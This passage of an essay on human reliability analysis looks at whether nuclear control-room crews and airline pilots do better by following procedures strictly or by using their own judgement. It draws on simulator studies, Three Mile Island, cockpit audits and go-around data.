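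In Norway, almost every method had only one team, so nobody could tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or from the team using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) therefore gave the same method to several teams. Four crews went through three scenarios at an American plant's simulator, and nine teams applied four methods. Teams that used the same method still reached different estimates, partly because they differed in how thoroughly they had examined what the crew would face. The study had even fewer crews than the fourteen in Norway, but the comparison between teams does not depend on the number of crews. It suggests that a plant would gain more from studying the task carefully than from changing its method.

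### Screens that don't match the procedure

SPAR-H rates the procedure and the displays separately, so it can miss a mismatch between them. For example, a clear procedure might require the operator to check that a valve is "available" when a well-designed screen shows only "open" or "closed". Both factors would get a multiplier of 1, which would leave the estimate unchanged.

Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, studied 59 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. They found interface deficiencies in about 43% of the events. The odds that an event involved a departure from procedure were 2.35 times as high when the interface was deficient. They want analysts to treat a mismatch between screen and procedure as a separate factor.

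The proposal makes sense, but the figures need careful reading. Xiao and colleagues describe the result as more than doubling the likelihood of a departure, which is true of the odds but not necessarily of the probability. If half of the events with a good interface involved a departure, an odds ratio of 2.35 would mean that about 70% of those with a bad one did. The sample is also small, at 59 events. All of them were serious enough to report, so we can't tell from them how often operators met a confusing screen and carried on without trouble. The researchers acknowledge the gaps in reporting and don't claim to have measured a causal effect for plants in general.

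### AI in the analysis

AI might help with the shortage of data. Gursel and colleagues review systems that classify past errors, predict new ones, recommend actions to operators or generate new data. One framework they describe, HuREX, collects records from nuclear simulators and events and estimates error probabilities from them with statistical models. If plants recorded their routine training sessions in a common format, analysts could collect far more runs than any single experiment provides, though the runs would come from crews who expect something to go wrong.

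Language models can also draft the analysis itself. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote technically coherent tube rupture scenarios and then a full IDHEAS-ECA analysis. Two experts in the method found that it had mixed up concepts from different methods and left out formal steps of the task analysis. Much stronger models have appeared since and may well avoid these errors. But the experts could only check whether the draft followed the method, since nobody knows the true probability of failure. A model that learns from past analyses might also repeat their assumptions, such as the assumption that diagnosis ends when the procedure begins. In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) list scarce data, opaque algorithms and reliance on expert judgement as persistent limits of the field. AI reduces the scarcity of data but adds to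 the opacity.

The most useful role for a language model may be to suggest failure scenarios. A team of analysts will think of the failures it has seen before, and a model could propose fifty more for people at the plant to reject or pursue. Asking the model for probabilities would be riskier, because a bad probability could stay in the risk model for years, while a bad suggestion would waste only a few minutes.

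### The objection from context

Researchers who start from situated action think that analysts who estimate human failure are looking for it in the wrong place. A valve may stick with some probability whoever is watching. The crews at Halden did not fail in that sense, because those who decided in time to start bleed and feed had no difficulty doing it. Seven crews were late because two gauges gave false readings, another source of water seemed close, and the procedure kept them working on it. A figure of 0.7 for "operator fails to start bleed and feed" shows none of these causes, and a manager who reads it may conclude that the operators need more training.

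Some specialists in human reliability have made much the same complaint. In *Context and human reliability analysis*, Dougherty (1993) objected that methods which split a task into steps have no rule for when to stop splitting, so the analyst never reaches a natural unit with its own probability. He thought methods based mainly on the time available had the opposite fault, because they hardly examined the task. He wanted to keep the analysis but start it from the situation.

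Dougherty's main example is the loss of feedwater at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985. The procedure called for a form of bleed and feed that no plant had ever used. The operators held off because they believed that colleagues working on the backup feedwater pumps would get them running again. The colleagues did, but after the point at which the procedure required the operators to act. The utility then changed the procedure to match what the operators had done. Dougherty says that the regulator kept the plant shut for 14 months over the violation, although the event had also exposed a series of equipment faults.

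He calls the operators' decision the best one available, which is a strong claim to make after the event. The repair at Davis-Besse came in time, but several crews at Halden in Norway took a similar gamble on another source of water and their steam generators ran dry. These outcomes can't settle how long a crew should wait, which depends on how likely the repair is to succeed and how quickly the steam generators are emptying.

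Defenders of estimation can point out that this is a question about probabilities. Somebody has to choose the level at which crews following the procedure stop waiting, and whoever chooses it is guessing about repairs and crews, whether or not they record the guess. Writing the estimate down lets colleagues challenge it. Defenders can also answer that a human error probability always applies to stated conditions, and that methods such as MERMOS start from the circumstances and only then estimate a probability.

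This is a good answer to the objection that the analysis has to ignore context, but it gives less reason to trust the numbers. Given the Halden results, a plant would be unwise to rely on the difference between estimates of 0.02 and 0.05, or to accept a low estimate from an analyst who had not considered what the crew would see on its gauges. The plant can reasonably use the analysis to find tasks where crews are likely to be misled, and to compare remedies for the same task.

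The objection also applies to the definition of failure, which analysts often take from the procedure. At Davis-Besse, an analyst using such a definition would have recorded a failure for any crew that passed the procedure's starting point without acting, but a success for the same decision after the utility rewrote the procedure. Defining failure by what happens to the plant, such as damage to the core, avoids this problem and lets the analyst count a departure from the procedure as a success if it works.

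## Can a procedure spare operators the diagnosis?

One team of analysts in the Halden study assumed that diagnosis was over once a crew had entered its symptom-based procedures. The industry adopted those procedures because of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant (TMI) in Pennsylvania, where a crew misread what was happening for more than two hours and their error destroyed the reactor.

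### Three Mile Island

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of TMI's second reactor stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit had risen, and a relief valve had opened to let steam out. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed only that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean the valve had shut.

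The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor. Operators used the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank with water at the bottom and steam above, to judge how much water the circuit held. A valve at the top of this tank was open, so the level rose even though the circuit was losing water. After about five and a half minutes, steam bubbles in the reactor were pushing still more water into the tank.

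According to the President's Commission on the Accident at TMI, the operators had been trained to keep the tank from filling up, because pressure is hard to control in a full system. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, saw the tank's level rising, shut down one pump and cut the other's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then began draining water from the reactor, which was already short of water.

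Other signs pointed to the leak, but the crew found an innocent explanation for some of them. An emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered a reading of about 230°F, and records show readings as high as 285°F. But the pipe often ran close to 200°F because of a small existing leak, and Zewe expected it to be hot for a while after the valve had opened. Water collected in the basement of the containment building, but nobody connected it with the valve. An hour into the accident, the pumps that circulate water through the reactor began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew followed its training and switched them off to protect them.

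Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, but he also said the crew could think of nothing else to do. It took almost another hour to restore full injection, and by then as much as two-thirds of the core had been above the water. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor never ran again.

The commission thought that falling pressure and a steady temperature should have been enough to reveal a leak. The crew had both readings but believed the system contained too much water, and most of its actions were reasonable given that belief. The crew failed more in assessing the situation than in following procedures, although the written procedures were not much help either.

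### Why procedures sorted by event did not help

Plants at the time had a separate procedure for each event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater. The UN nuclear agency's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (IAEA, 1985) calls these event-oriented. Each can give the best response to its event, because the writer knows which event it is for. But the crew must identify the event before choosing a procedure, and a crew that thinks the plant has too much water has no reason to open the procedure for a leak.

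The procedures also mostly covered single events from the plant's safety report. At TMI the feedwater pumps had stopped, the relief valve had stuck, and closed valves blocked the emergency feedwater for the first eight minutes. Nobody can write a procedure for every combination, since even 20 possible faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called the procedures for the accident "at least very confusing" and thought operators could read them as supporting the crew's actions. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned, after a similar incident elsewhere, that operators might switch off the emergency cooling by mistake. He asked for clear instructions to operators, but none were issued.

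### From entry condition to safety function

A good example of a symptom-based procedure is the one for responding to a loss of heat sink, when the steam generators can no longer carry heat away from the reactor. American crews used it in the simulator study described below.

Suppose the reactor trips and all feedwater stops. The trip sends the crew to procedure E-0, where they check whether safety injection has started or is needed. It hasn't started and isn't needed, so they move to the procedure for an ordinary trip. Meanwhile the shift technical advisor, an engineering post that the industry created after TMI, works through a set of short decision charts, each of which covers one critical safety function, such as core cooling or the heat sink, and ends in a colour. If the heat sink chart ends in red, the crew must leave the ordinary trip procedure for the one on loss of heat sink.

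There the crew tries to get feedwater back, and no step requires anyone to know why the pumps stopped. The crew opens a relief valve to lower the pressure in the reactor circuit, then closes it. It blocks the automatic start of safety injection, which the next steps could otherwise trigger needlessly. Then it lowers the pressure in the steam generators so that the weaker condensate pumps can push water in. If that works, the heat sink is back and the crew returns to the procedure it left. If the level in three of the four steam generators falls below 24%, the crew stops trying to restore feedwater and goes to bleed and feed.

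A rule of this kind could have saved the reactor at TMI. In the later procedures for a loss of coolant, a crew may cut back safety injection only if the pressure in the reactor circuit is stable or rising. At TMI the pressure was falling, so a crew that followed the rule would have left the pumps on even if it did not suspect the relief valve. The commission concluded that this would have reduced the accident to a minor inconvenience.

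American procedures are only partly symptom-based, though. After E-0 the crew still goes to a procedure for a particular kind of event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, and the charts are a backup in case the crew chooses the wrong one. The IAEA recommended combining event-oriented and symptom-based procedures, because the first contain the best recovery and the second work without a correct diagnosis. It also warned that the two might contradict each other.

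### The state-oriented approach

The French company EDF went further with its *approche par états*. In the IAEA's classification, a symptom-oriented procedure links each abnormal reading to an action, and a function-oriented one groups readings relevant to one safety function. A state-oriented procedure combines the readings for all the safety functions to define the whole plant's state. Each state has its own set of actions, regardless of how the plant reached it. Only a limited number of states require different actions, even though faults can combine in a practically endless number of ways.

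If the reactor is short of water but the steam generators can still remove heat, for example, the crew responds the same way whether the cause is a broken pipe or a stuck valve. The crew also reassesses the plant's state at regular intervals, which gives it another chance to notice an earlier mistake or a second fault that has since developed.

EDF later computerised the approach in its four N4 reactors. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes a May 1998 incident at one of them, Civaux 1. The operators wanted to take actions that the current procedure did not require, and they had to work outside the system to do so, which delayed them. So even with computerised procedures, the operators had formed their own view of the plant and were comparing the procedure with it.

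### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994), a study for the American nuclear regulator, examined whether crews following procedures still need their own view of the situation. Up to 11 crews from each of two plants took part, some of them regular shift crews and others office staff who kept up their licences. The crews dealt with two emergencies on their own plants' training simulators. In one, reactor coolant leaked into a low-pressure system outside the main circuit. In the other, the plant lost all feedwater while a relief valve leaked. Each plant ran its own version of both emergencies, making four scenarios. After the researchers dropped a few runs, 38 cases remained.

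The researchers filmed the crews and transcribed what they said about the faults. They set aside everything a crew did because the current step required it and studied the rest, such as looking up a pipe diagram or questioning whether a step made sense. They found six kinds of situation that the procedures did not fully cover:

- A step required the crew to "identify and isolate" a leak, with no method for doing so.
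- The plant had a procedure for the leak, but the crew could not get to it by following the steps.
- The crew had to work out whether falling pressure came from its own cooling of the plant or from a fault.
- Some steps were wrong for the circumstances. After crews had restored feedwater, the procedure they returned to contained steps that would have cut it off again.
- The crew was on an unproductive path through the procedures and had to find a better one.
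- The crew had to decide whether to start a safety system that would help with one problem and hinder work on another.

Even a yes-or-no step could need interpretation. Crews had to check whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". Falling pressure can mean a broken steam line, but here it was falling because the crews were cooling the plant. A literal "no" would have sent them back to the beginning. Their training allowed for this. "It's pretty much controlled, so it's stable," one shift supervisor decided. Of the 12 crews that met the step with falling pressure, nine counted it as stable.

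Crews also caught errors because they understood the plant. Three crews missed a branch in E-0 and continued down the wrong path. Two steps later they had to confirm an automatic action that they knew had not happened, and all three went back and found their mistake. Another crew caught an error in the procedure itself, which would have sent them to the instructions for a ruptured tube precisely because there was no sign of one.

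### A leak the procedures could not reach

The second plant's version of the coolant leak shows best how a sound set of procedures can leave a crew stuck. High-pressure reactor coolant leaked through two valves into the residual heat removal system, a low-pressure system that cools the reactor after shutdown. It then escaped through a relief valve into a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. To the crews this looked like an ordinary leak inside containment, and their procedures led them to the procedure for that kind of leak.

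A step in that procedure would have sent them to the right one if there had been radiation in the auxiliary building next door. The researchers had timed the leak so that the radiation would appear only after the crews had passed the step, and the rules for using the procedures gave them no reason to go back. Two crews never reached the step, because they had already moved to another procedure. Only one of the nine crews had a prescribed route to the instructions for its leak.

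The others had to reason their way there. Five crews grew suspicious because pressure and humidity in the containment building had risen less than they should have, given how fast the plant was losing water. Most crews then went through what could be feeding the burst tank and found strange readings in the residual heat removal system that no alarm had flagged. All nine eventually realised that this system had a problem. By then it was also leaking into another cooling system through a broken heat exchanger, which at least seven crews tried to isolate.

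One crew also got caught in a loop. The leak procedure sent the crew to another procedure because pressure was rising slightly. There they stopped a pump, which made the pressure fall, so they were sent back to the leak procedure, where they restarted the pump and the pressure rose again. The water coming in roughly matched the water leaking out, so this could have gone on indefinitely. On the second pass, the technical advisor realized that "we're never going to get there this way", meaning to the procedure for cooling the plant down. He suggested leaving the pump off so that pressure would still be falling when they reached the step that had been sending them back. An expert on the guidelines later told the researchers that it would have been better to restart the pump and ignore the step the second time. Either way, the crew had to depart from the written procedure, and they needed to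 know what the steps were for to do so safely.

Following the procedure and looking for the leak both take attention, and one crew at this plant split the two jobs. The supervisor and one operator continued the emergency procedure while the shift supervisor and another operator looked for the leak. At one point, the pair looking for the leak had shut off a cooling loop that the other pair needed for their next step, but the two pairs were talking to each other and quickly resolved the conflict.

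### How often crews got it wrong

Roth and colleagues write in their summary that in each scenario at least one crew, or about 10%, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. Their detailed results look worse. In the first plant's version of the coolant leak, eight of 11 crews found an explanation as complete as the evidence allowed. Two crews thought there were two separate leaks, and one never got beyond a vague idea of where the problem was. In the second plant's version, one crew member saw that the tank had burst but never told the supervisor, who continued without knowing.

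The feedwater scenarios contained the fault from TMI, a relief valve that leaked although its indicator showed it closed. Across the two versions, 15 crews faced this leak and five never identified it. Their procedures were far better than the TMI crew's, but were directing them to the lost feedwater and gave no guidance on the valve. The leak was also hard to see because cooling the plant lowers pressure too, and some crews that had no leak worried that they had one.

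Corrections often came from a second person. In the first plant's coolant leak, three crews began with an implausible explanation and later replaced it with a good one. Each time, the better idea came from someone other than the person who had suggested the first. That fits Frederick's recollection that a newcomer thought of closing the backup valve at TMI.

The project had begun with an early artificial intelligence program, the Cognitive Environment Simulation, which modelled how operators reason about a failing plant. In a small earlier trial, the program and human crews had worked on the same two coolant leaks. Both used the same evidence and followed the same line of reasoning, but the program detected disturbances sooner and traced their implications more thoroughly. The crews did most of their thinking when the procedure left them time.

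The comparison was uneven. The program had no procedure to carry out, and the researchers tried to add one but could not produce complete runs before the project moved on. One pair of training instructors handled each leak. Still, the trial suggests that crews miss things partly because the procedure keeps them busy.

### A caution that crews did not use

The first plant's feedwater scenario suggests that crews need more than discretion. Just before the step in which crews blocked the automatic start of safety injection, the procedure included a caution that they might have to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Conditions then degraded badly. The relief valve leaked, a steam bubble formed at the top of the reactor, and in one run the water level in the reactor fell to 76%.

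Six of the eight crews discussed starting injection or going straight to bleed and feed, and a seventh said afterwards that it would have done so if things had got worse. Only one decided to start injection, after hearing from its technical advisor. Most of the others looked for an instruction to start it, found none, and carried on. Only four crews had read the caution aloud, and none mentioned it when they discussed what to do. In the debriefing, six crews said that they could not act until they met an explicit criterion, such as a water level below 40% in the reactor. When the instructor pointed to the caution, they didn't think it applied.

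Waiting may not have been a mistake. Injection would have made it harder to recover feedwater, and one supervisor weighed this up and concluded, "We have a problem but it is not yet critical." The instructors ended the runs long before the level came near 40%, so nobody knows what harm waiting would have done. But few crews considered the trade-off. People who have trained for years to act on numbers may not recognise a vague phrase as permission to use their judgement. Grote's point about giving shunters discretion without preparing them for it applies to licensed reactor operators too.

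### Three views of what procedures are for

Roth and colleagues distinguish three views of emergency procedures, which Massaiu later spelled out in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (2016). On the first view, procedures should contain detailed guidance for every contingency, and a procedure that forces crews to improvise needs rewriting. Frederick came to hold something like this view, and said that no operator should ever face a situation that an engineer had not analysed beforehand.

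On the second view, procedures only have to prevent core damage, even if they aren't the best response to every situation. A crew that follows them strictly may lose time but will keep the core safe. Improvising could make things worse, so crews that improvise need retraining. On the third view, procedures are a systematic approach that works only if the crew understands both the plant and the purpose of the steps, so crews need training in judgement.

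The simulator data are weaker evidence against the first view than they may seem, because rewriting procedures does help. The first plant's procedures had no route from the ordinary leak procedure to the right one, but a newer version of the industry's guidelines had already added one. The second plant's procedures did have such a route, which left a smaller gap: eight of nine crews still couldn't use it because the radiation appeared too late.

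The second view is harder to dismiss. No run went on long enough to show whether a strictly obedient crew would have damaged the core, and advocates can say that the charts would have caught the problem in time. But they have difficulty defending obedience to the loop, which would have kept the crew from starting the cooldown, and to the steps that would have undone the recovery by cutting off the feedwater again. The guideline writers had foreseen the feedwater problem and, in their background document, told operators to use some judgement when returning to an earlier procedure, so they too held the third view in part.

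The data support the third view as a description of what crews have to do. But a third of the crews that faced the leaking relief valve never found it, so the data don't show that crews do this well enough. The researchers designed the scenarios to contain gaps, so the study shows what happens when crews meet a gap but not how often that happens.

### Later simulator studies

Procedures have gaps in real events too. When a steam generator tube ruptured at Palo Verde in Arizona in 1993, the radiation monitors twice failed to show an alarm at the step where the crew checked for one. The crew had learned to follow procedures strictly and did not repeat the step. The crew eventually worked out what had happened and deliberately switched to a procedure for restoring safety functions, which gave it another chance to diagnose the rupture.

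Researchers at Halden built a scenario on this event for the study of 14 Swedish crews. According to Massaiu, nine crews reached the right procedure through their own reasoning rather than by following a prescribed transition. Some specialists attributed this to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures, so the researchers invited five crews from three American plants, where crews follow procedures more strictly.

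The American crews differed widely, even within one plant. When coolant leaked outside containment, three of five crews tried to find and isolate the leak in ways the procedures did not mention. When a plant worker called one crew to ask for some valves to be opened for a radiation sample, the crew waited for the procedure to reach that point, forgot the request, and missed a chance to correct its diagnosis. In a loss of heat sink, two crews that kept strictly to the procedures cooled the reactor with emergency injection for 118 and 137 minutes, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the other three. Those two crews also cooled it too fast, which puts stress on the reactor vessel.

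Massaiu concludes that stricter crews performed worse. Part of this result was inevitable, because the researchers had designed the scenarios so that literal compliance would cause trouble. He argues that the strict crews also did worse in ways the designers had not planned, such as the forgotten valves. This strengthens his conclusion a little, but weaker crews may cling to the text because they are already struggling, in which case strictness would be a symptom of poor performance rather than its cause.

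*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) re-examines recordings of what appear to be the same five crews. The researchers found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Operators also made mistakes by relying on knowledge of their home plant that did not hold for the simulated one. The researchers think the procedures made both problems worse. Both procedures and experience can therefore reinforce a wrong belief.

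The most useful study counted every decision that six Swedish crews made deliberately and without direction from the current step of the procedure. About 60% of these decisions had good consequences for the plant. Fernandes and colleagues give 67%, from a later publication that probably covers the same crews. Crews that performed better overall did not make more of these decisions, but more of theirs turned out well. The bad decisions came mostly from a weak grasp of the engineering, such as how heat moves through the plant in an unusual accident.

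Massaiu reads this as support for letting operators adapt. The support is weaker than it sounds, because a third or more of the decisions did not help. A simple count also gives a trivial early action the same weight as one that endangers the core, and it does not show what would have happened if the crew had followed the step. Massaiu himself says there is no definitive answer yet on whether such decisions make plants safer.

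He does suggest why crews are not better at it. Simulator training usually covers the first hour after an event, when the procedures are most detailed, but gaps in them are more common later. The technical advisors, whom the industry introduced to provide an independent view, often end up helping the crew follow the procedure.

### What a decisive study would need

None of these studies randomly assigned crews to follow procedures strictly or to have more freedom. A decisive study would do that and train each group properly for its way of working. Otherwise, any difference between strict and flexible crews may only reflect how capable the crews already were.

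The scenarios would also have to be fair to both sides. Most studies so far have used emergencies in which the procedure has a gap. These need to be mixed with emergencies in which the procedure is right but looks wrong, perhaps because a gauge has failed, so that a crew that trusts its own judgement too readily does worse. The mix should reflect how often each kind happens in real plants. The runs should continue until the plant is safe or the core is damaged, and the people who score them should not know which group a crew belongs to.

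The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. If flexible crews succeeded in 80% of emergencies and strict crews in 60%, researchers would need about 80 crews in each group, with one run per crew, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is more crews than all the studies described here had combined. Several runs per crew would reduce the number somewhat. Roth and colleagues ran their scenarios during the crews' regular training, and if a few dozen plants with similar procedures agreed to do the same, researchers could reach that number within a few training cycles.

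## Do departures from procedure cause harm?

Researchers have to stage emergencies in simulators, but airlines make tens of millions of ordinary flights a year, and observers can ride along on some of them. These observers can count how often crews depart from procedure when nothing much is going wrong.

### Accident files and safe flights

In 1987 two Boeing analysts, Les Lautman and Peter Gallimore, published an influential study of crew-caused accidents. According to Boorman (2001), research by them and others showed that procedural errors, especially with checklists, caused or contributed to a substantial number of accidents and incidents. Boeing responded by looking for better ways to present checklists. Dekker disputes the logic of the 1987 study because safe flights may contain as many deviations as flights that crash.

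Accident records alone can't show whether flights with deliberate departures from procedure are more likely to crash, because that also depends on how common departures are on safe flights. Suppose investigators find a deliberate departure in three-quarters of accident flights. If half of safe flights also contain one, a flight with a departure is three times as likely to crash as a flight without. If three-quarters of safe flights contain one, the two kinds of flight are equally likely to crash.

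The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990. Where possible, the board compared the circumstances of these flights, such as whether the pilots were flying together for the first time, with examples of flights that had ended safely. But it had a list of the crew's errors only for the accident flights, so it could not compare errors between the two groups.

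A 1987 Boeing study, apparently the same one, also compared airlines. Over ten years, 16% of 347 operators had above-average rates of crew-caused accidents and accounted for more than 80% of the total. G. M. Bruggink, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation (1988), takes this as proof that airlines are not equally safe. They probably aren't, but chance alone could produce a similar pattern. If 347 airlines were equally safe and the same size, 60 random accidents would be spread across about 55 of them, or 16%. Those airlines would all have above-average rates and would account for every accident.

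According to Lauber's *Human Performance And Aviation Safety* (1989), Lautman and Gallimore also looked for what distinguished the safest airlines and listed management emphasis on safety first. Lauber, then a member of the NTSB, thought managers should show this emphasis through rigid adherence to standard procedures, good equipment and thorough training. If the same airlines do all three, their safety records don't show how much the adherence contributes.

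### Observers in the cockpit

A Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) provides counts from ordinary flights. The method began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots were using what it had taught them about teamwork. The FAA says analysts found too little in existing records about whether crews followed procedures, so University of Texas researchers worked with the airline to observe crews at work.

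In an audit, a trained observer sits in the jump seat, a spare cockpit seat, during a scheduled flight. Crews can refuse to be observed. The records are anonymous, managers and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together, and nobody is punished for what the observer sees. The FAA's *AC 120-90* (2006) compares an audit to an annual medical check-up, which can find a problem before it does damage.

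The observer notes threats, errors and undesired aircraft states. A threat, such as a thunderstorm or a complicated radio instruction, comes from outside the crew. An error is a deviation from what the crew or the airline intended. An undesired aircraft state is a condition that needlessly adds risk, such as flying too fast close to the runway.

*Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) classifies conscious violations of procedures or regulations as "intentional noncompliance", separate from slips in carrying out a procedure, misunderstandings, lack of skill, and needlessly risky decisions that no rule covers.

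Observers have to infer what the pilots intended. Sometimes this is easy, because the pilots say they are going to break a rule. If a crew misses the same call four or five times in one phase of flight, observers record the misses as one intentional error. That is a sensible guess, but it can count forgetfulness as disobedience. The counts may also be low, since the pilots know that someone is watching.

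### Departures on half of all flights

By 2013 the archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. James Klinect, whose company maintains it, told a conference that observers had recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of the flights (Werfelman, 2013, *Intentionally Noncompliant*). The most common departures included leaving out altitude calls, running checklists from memory and starting taxi duties while still on the runway.

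Crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights with no intentional departures from procedure, 3.9 on flights with one, and 7.5 on flights with two or more.

A departure from procedure might lead to further errors. In one case from the archive, air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to keep to 160 knots on the approach. The captain told the first officer to slow down anyway, because another rule required the aircraft to be stable by 1,500 feet. He did not tell the controller. Controllers use speeds to keep aircraft apart, and this one still assumed that the 777 was flying at 160 knots.

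The averages don't show that departures generally cause errors in this way, because something else may cause both the departures and the errors. In Klinect's data, all three groups of flights had about the same number of threats, so harder flights probably don't explain both, although a simple count gives a rain shower the same weight as a thunderstorm.

Crew habits are a more likely explanation. A crew that is casual about checklists may be casual about much else, and whole groups of pilots share some habits. Helmreich and his co-authors found that intentional noncompliance made up 17% of errors in one fleet and 53% in another at the same airline. These are shares of errors, not rates per flight, but individual pilots' choices would be unlikely to produce such a large difference by chance. Tiredness could also increase both intentional noncompliance and other errors, and an observer who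 writes everything down could increase the recorded number of both.

More errors don't always mean more harm. In the same study, crews at one airline made 2.5 errors per flight and crews at another made 0.86, but only 7% of the errors at the first airline had consequences, compared with 18% at the second. The two airlines therefore had almost the same rate of consequential errors, about 0.18 and 0.15 per flight. The first airline's crews also faced far fewer threats, so they may have had more room for error.

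Klinect said that crews mismanaged about 20% of intentional departures. He later clarified that LOSA counts a departure as mismanaged if it leads to another error or an undesired state, however the crew responded. So the figure means that about one departure in five had one of these outcomes, and it isn't evidence that poor handling leads to bad outcomes.

More recent figures come from 700 flights between 2019 and 2023 by the US Air Mobility Command, which operates military transport aircraft. Cord and Powell, in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, report at least one intentional departure on 40% of the flights and a mismanaged one on 10%, and say these rarely led to undesired states. They call a departure mismanaged if the crew did not recognise, trap or correct it. Their 10% is not comparable with Klinect's 20%, which is a share of departures rather than flights.

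Cord and Powell treat departures as signs of a flaw in the system, and the command has used them to simplify checklists and change procedures. That seems a good use of the data. But neither set of flights is large enough to show how departures affect the risk of an accident. Airlines have a few accidents per million flights, so observers would have to watch hundreds of thousands of flights to expect to see one.

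### Landing when the rule says go around

Continuing an unstable approach is a departure from procedure that is common enough, and closely enough linked to accidents, to allow a better estimate of harm. An aircraft coming in to land should be on course, at the right speed and set up for landing by a certain height, often 1,000 feet in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and airlines normally require the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

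Of every 1,000 approaches, about 40 are unstable, and crews go around from about one of those 40. In Klinect's archive, 87% of unstable approaches (about 35 of the 40) ended in an uneventful landing, and another 10% (about four) ended in a landing that was long, short or well off the centreline.

The accident record suggests that these approaches really are more dangerous. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, cite a study of sixteen years of runway excursions, in which aircraft ran off the side or end of the runway. Of those that happened on landing, 48% followed unstable approaches. If 4% of all approaches are unstable, an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion:

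(0.48 / 0.04) / (0.52 / 0.96) ≈ 22

A Boeing analysis of aircraft that ran off the end of the runway found that 68% had made stable approaches, which would put the figure at about 11. Both estimates are rough, because sources define "unstable" differently and a gusty tailwind can both upset an approach and lengthen a landing. Still, a common cause like this would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference.

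Going around has risks too. Flight crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. If crews went around from all 40 unstable approaches, about four would have such an outcome, about as many as now end in a poor landing. Exceeding a limit is usually less serious than leaving the runway, but the comparison shows why it matters which approaches the rule covers.

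Blajev and Curtis calculate that a decision to go around could prevent 54% of all accidents. This figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the go-arounds would end safely and that crews would recognise the need in time, although about half of the landing excursions followed approaches that had been stable until the landing itself.

### Why crews continue

The project surveyed 2,340 pilots. Researchers asked those who had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around from one in the past five years to describe one of the two events, chosen at random. Pilots describing a landing rated the instability an average of 2.4 on a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable it had seemed, while those describing a go-around rated it 4.2. A prompt to go around also seemed to make a difference. Across the whole survey, 56% of pilots who described a go-around remembered a prompt,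 compared with 13% of those who described a landing.

Blajev and Curtis conclude that the pilots who landed were less aware of the threats. But the researchers randomised which event a pilot described, not what the pilot had done. Pilots who landed also reported less wind shear, fewer slippery runways and better visibility, so some of them may have judged the risk to be lower because it was lower. However, many regretted landing, which suggests they no longer thought the decision was sound.

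Airlines gave pilots little reason to go around. Fewer than half of the pilots who described a landing said that their company reprimanded pilots for continuing an unstable approach. Managers also seemed to pay little attention to the problem. In a second survey, only 42% of the 128 managers estimated how often their own airline's pilots complied with the go-around policy. Their average estimate was 34%, but the industry rate is about 3%. Many airlines' flight data programmes report an approach only if it breaks more than one limit, although the policy usually requires a go-around when an approach breaks just one.

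### Should the crews or the criteria change?

Both the go-around rule and crews' compliance with it should change, but the rule's criteria need attention first. A rule that crews ignore 97% of the time is little help to a first officer who wants to tell a captain to go around. The rule also treats a slightly fast approach the same whether the runway is long and dry or short and icy. Pilots in the survey thought that an aircraft should be on its proper path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent as late as 500 feet.

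Blajev and Curtis propose separate limits for these, with some room for judgement. For example, an airline might require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could agree before the descent to allow ten. This would be a process rule in Grote's sense. The timing matters because the pilots would decide before they were committed to landing.

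If airlines relax the rule and then pay it no more attention than before, crews could drift past the new limits as they did past the old ones. But a couple of airlines told the project that their compliance was close to 100%, so low compliance is not inevitable. Blajev and Curtis also recommend automatic warnings of an unstable approach, which would spare a junior pilot from having to challenge a captain on a matter of opinion.

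Airlines can also prevent unstable approaches. Klinect found that 70% of them had no clear link to an outside threat and attributed these to poor hand flying. Airlines with rates below 1% typically asked crews to be stable by 1,500 feet, which is stricter than the usual rule, and asked pilots who had flown unstable approaches why they happened. An earlier target leaves time to correct the approach before a go-around becomes compulsory, so airlines could combine it with more realistic limits lower down.

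### Railway yards, hangars and chemical plants

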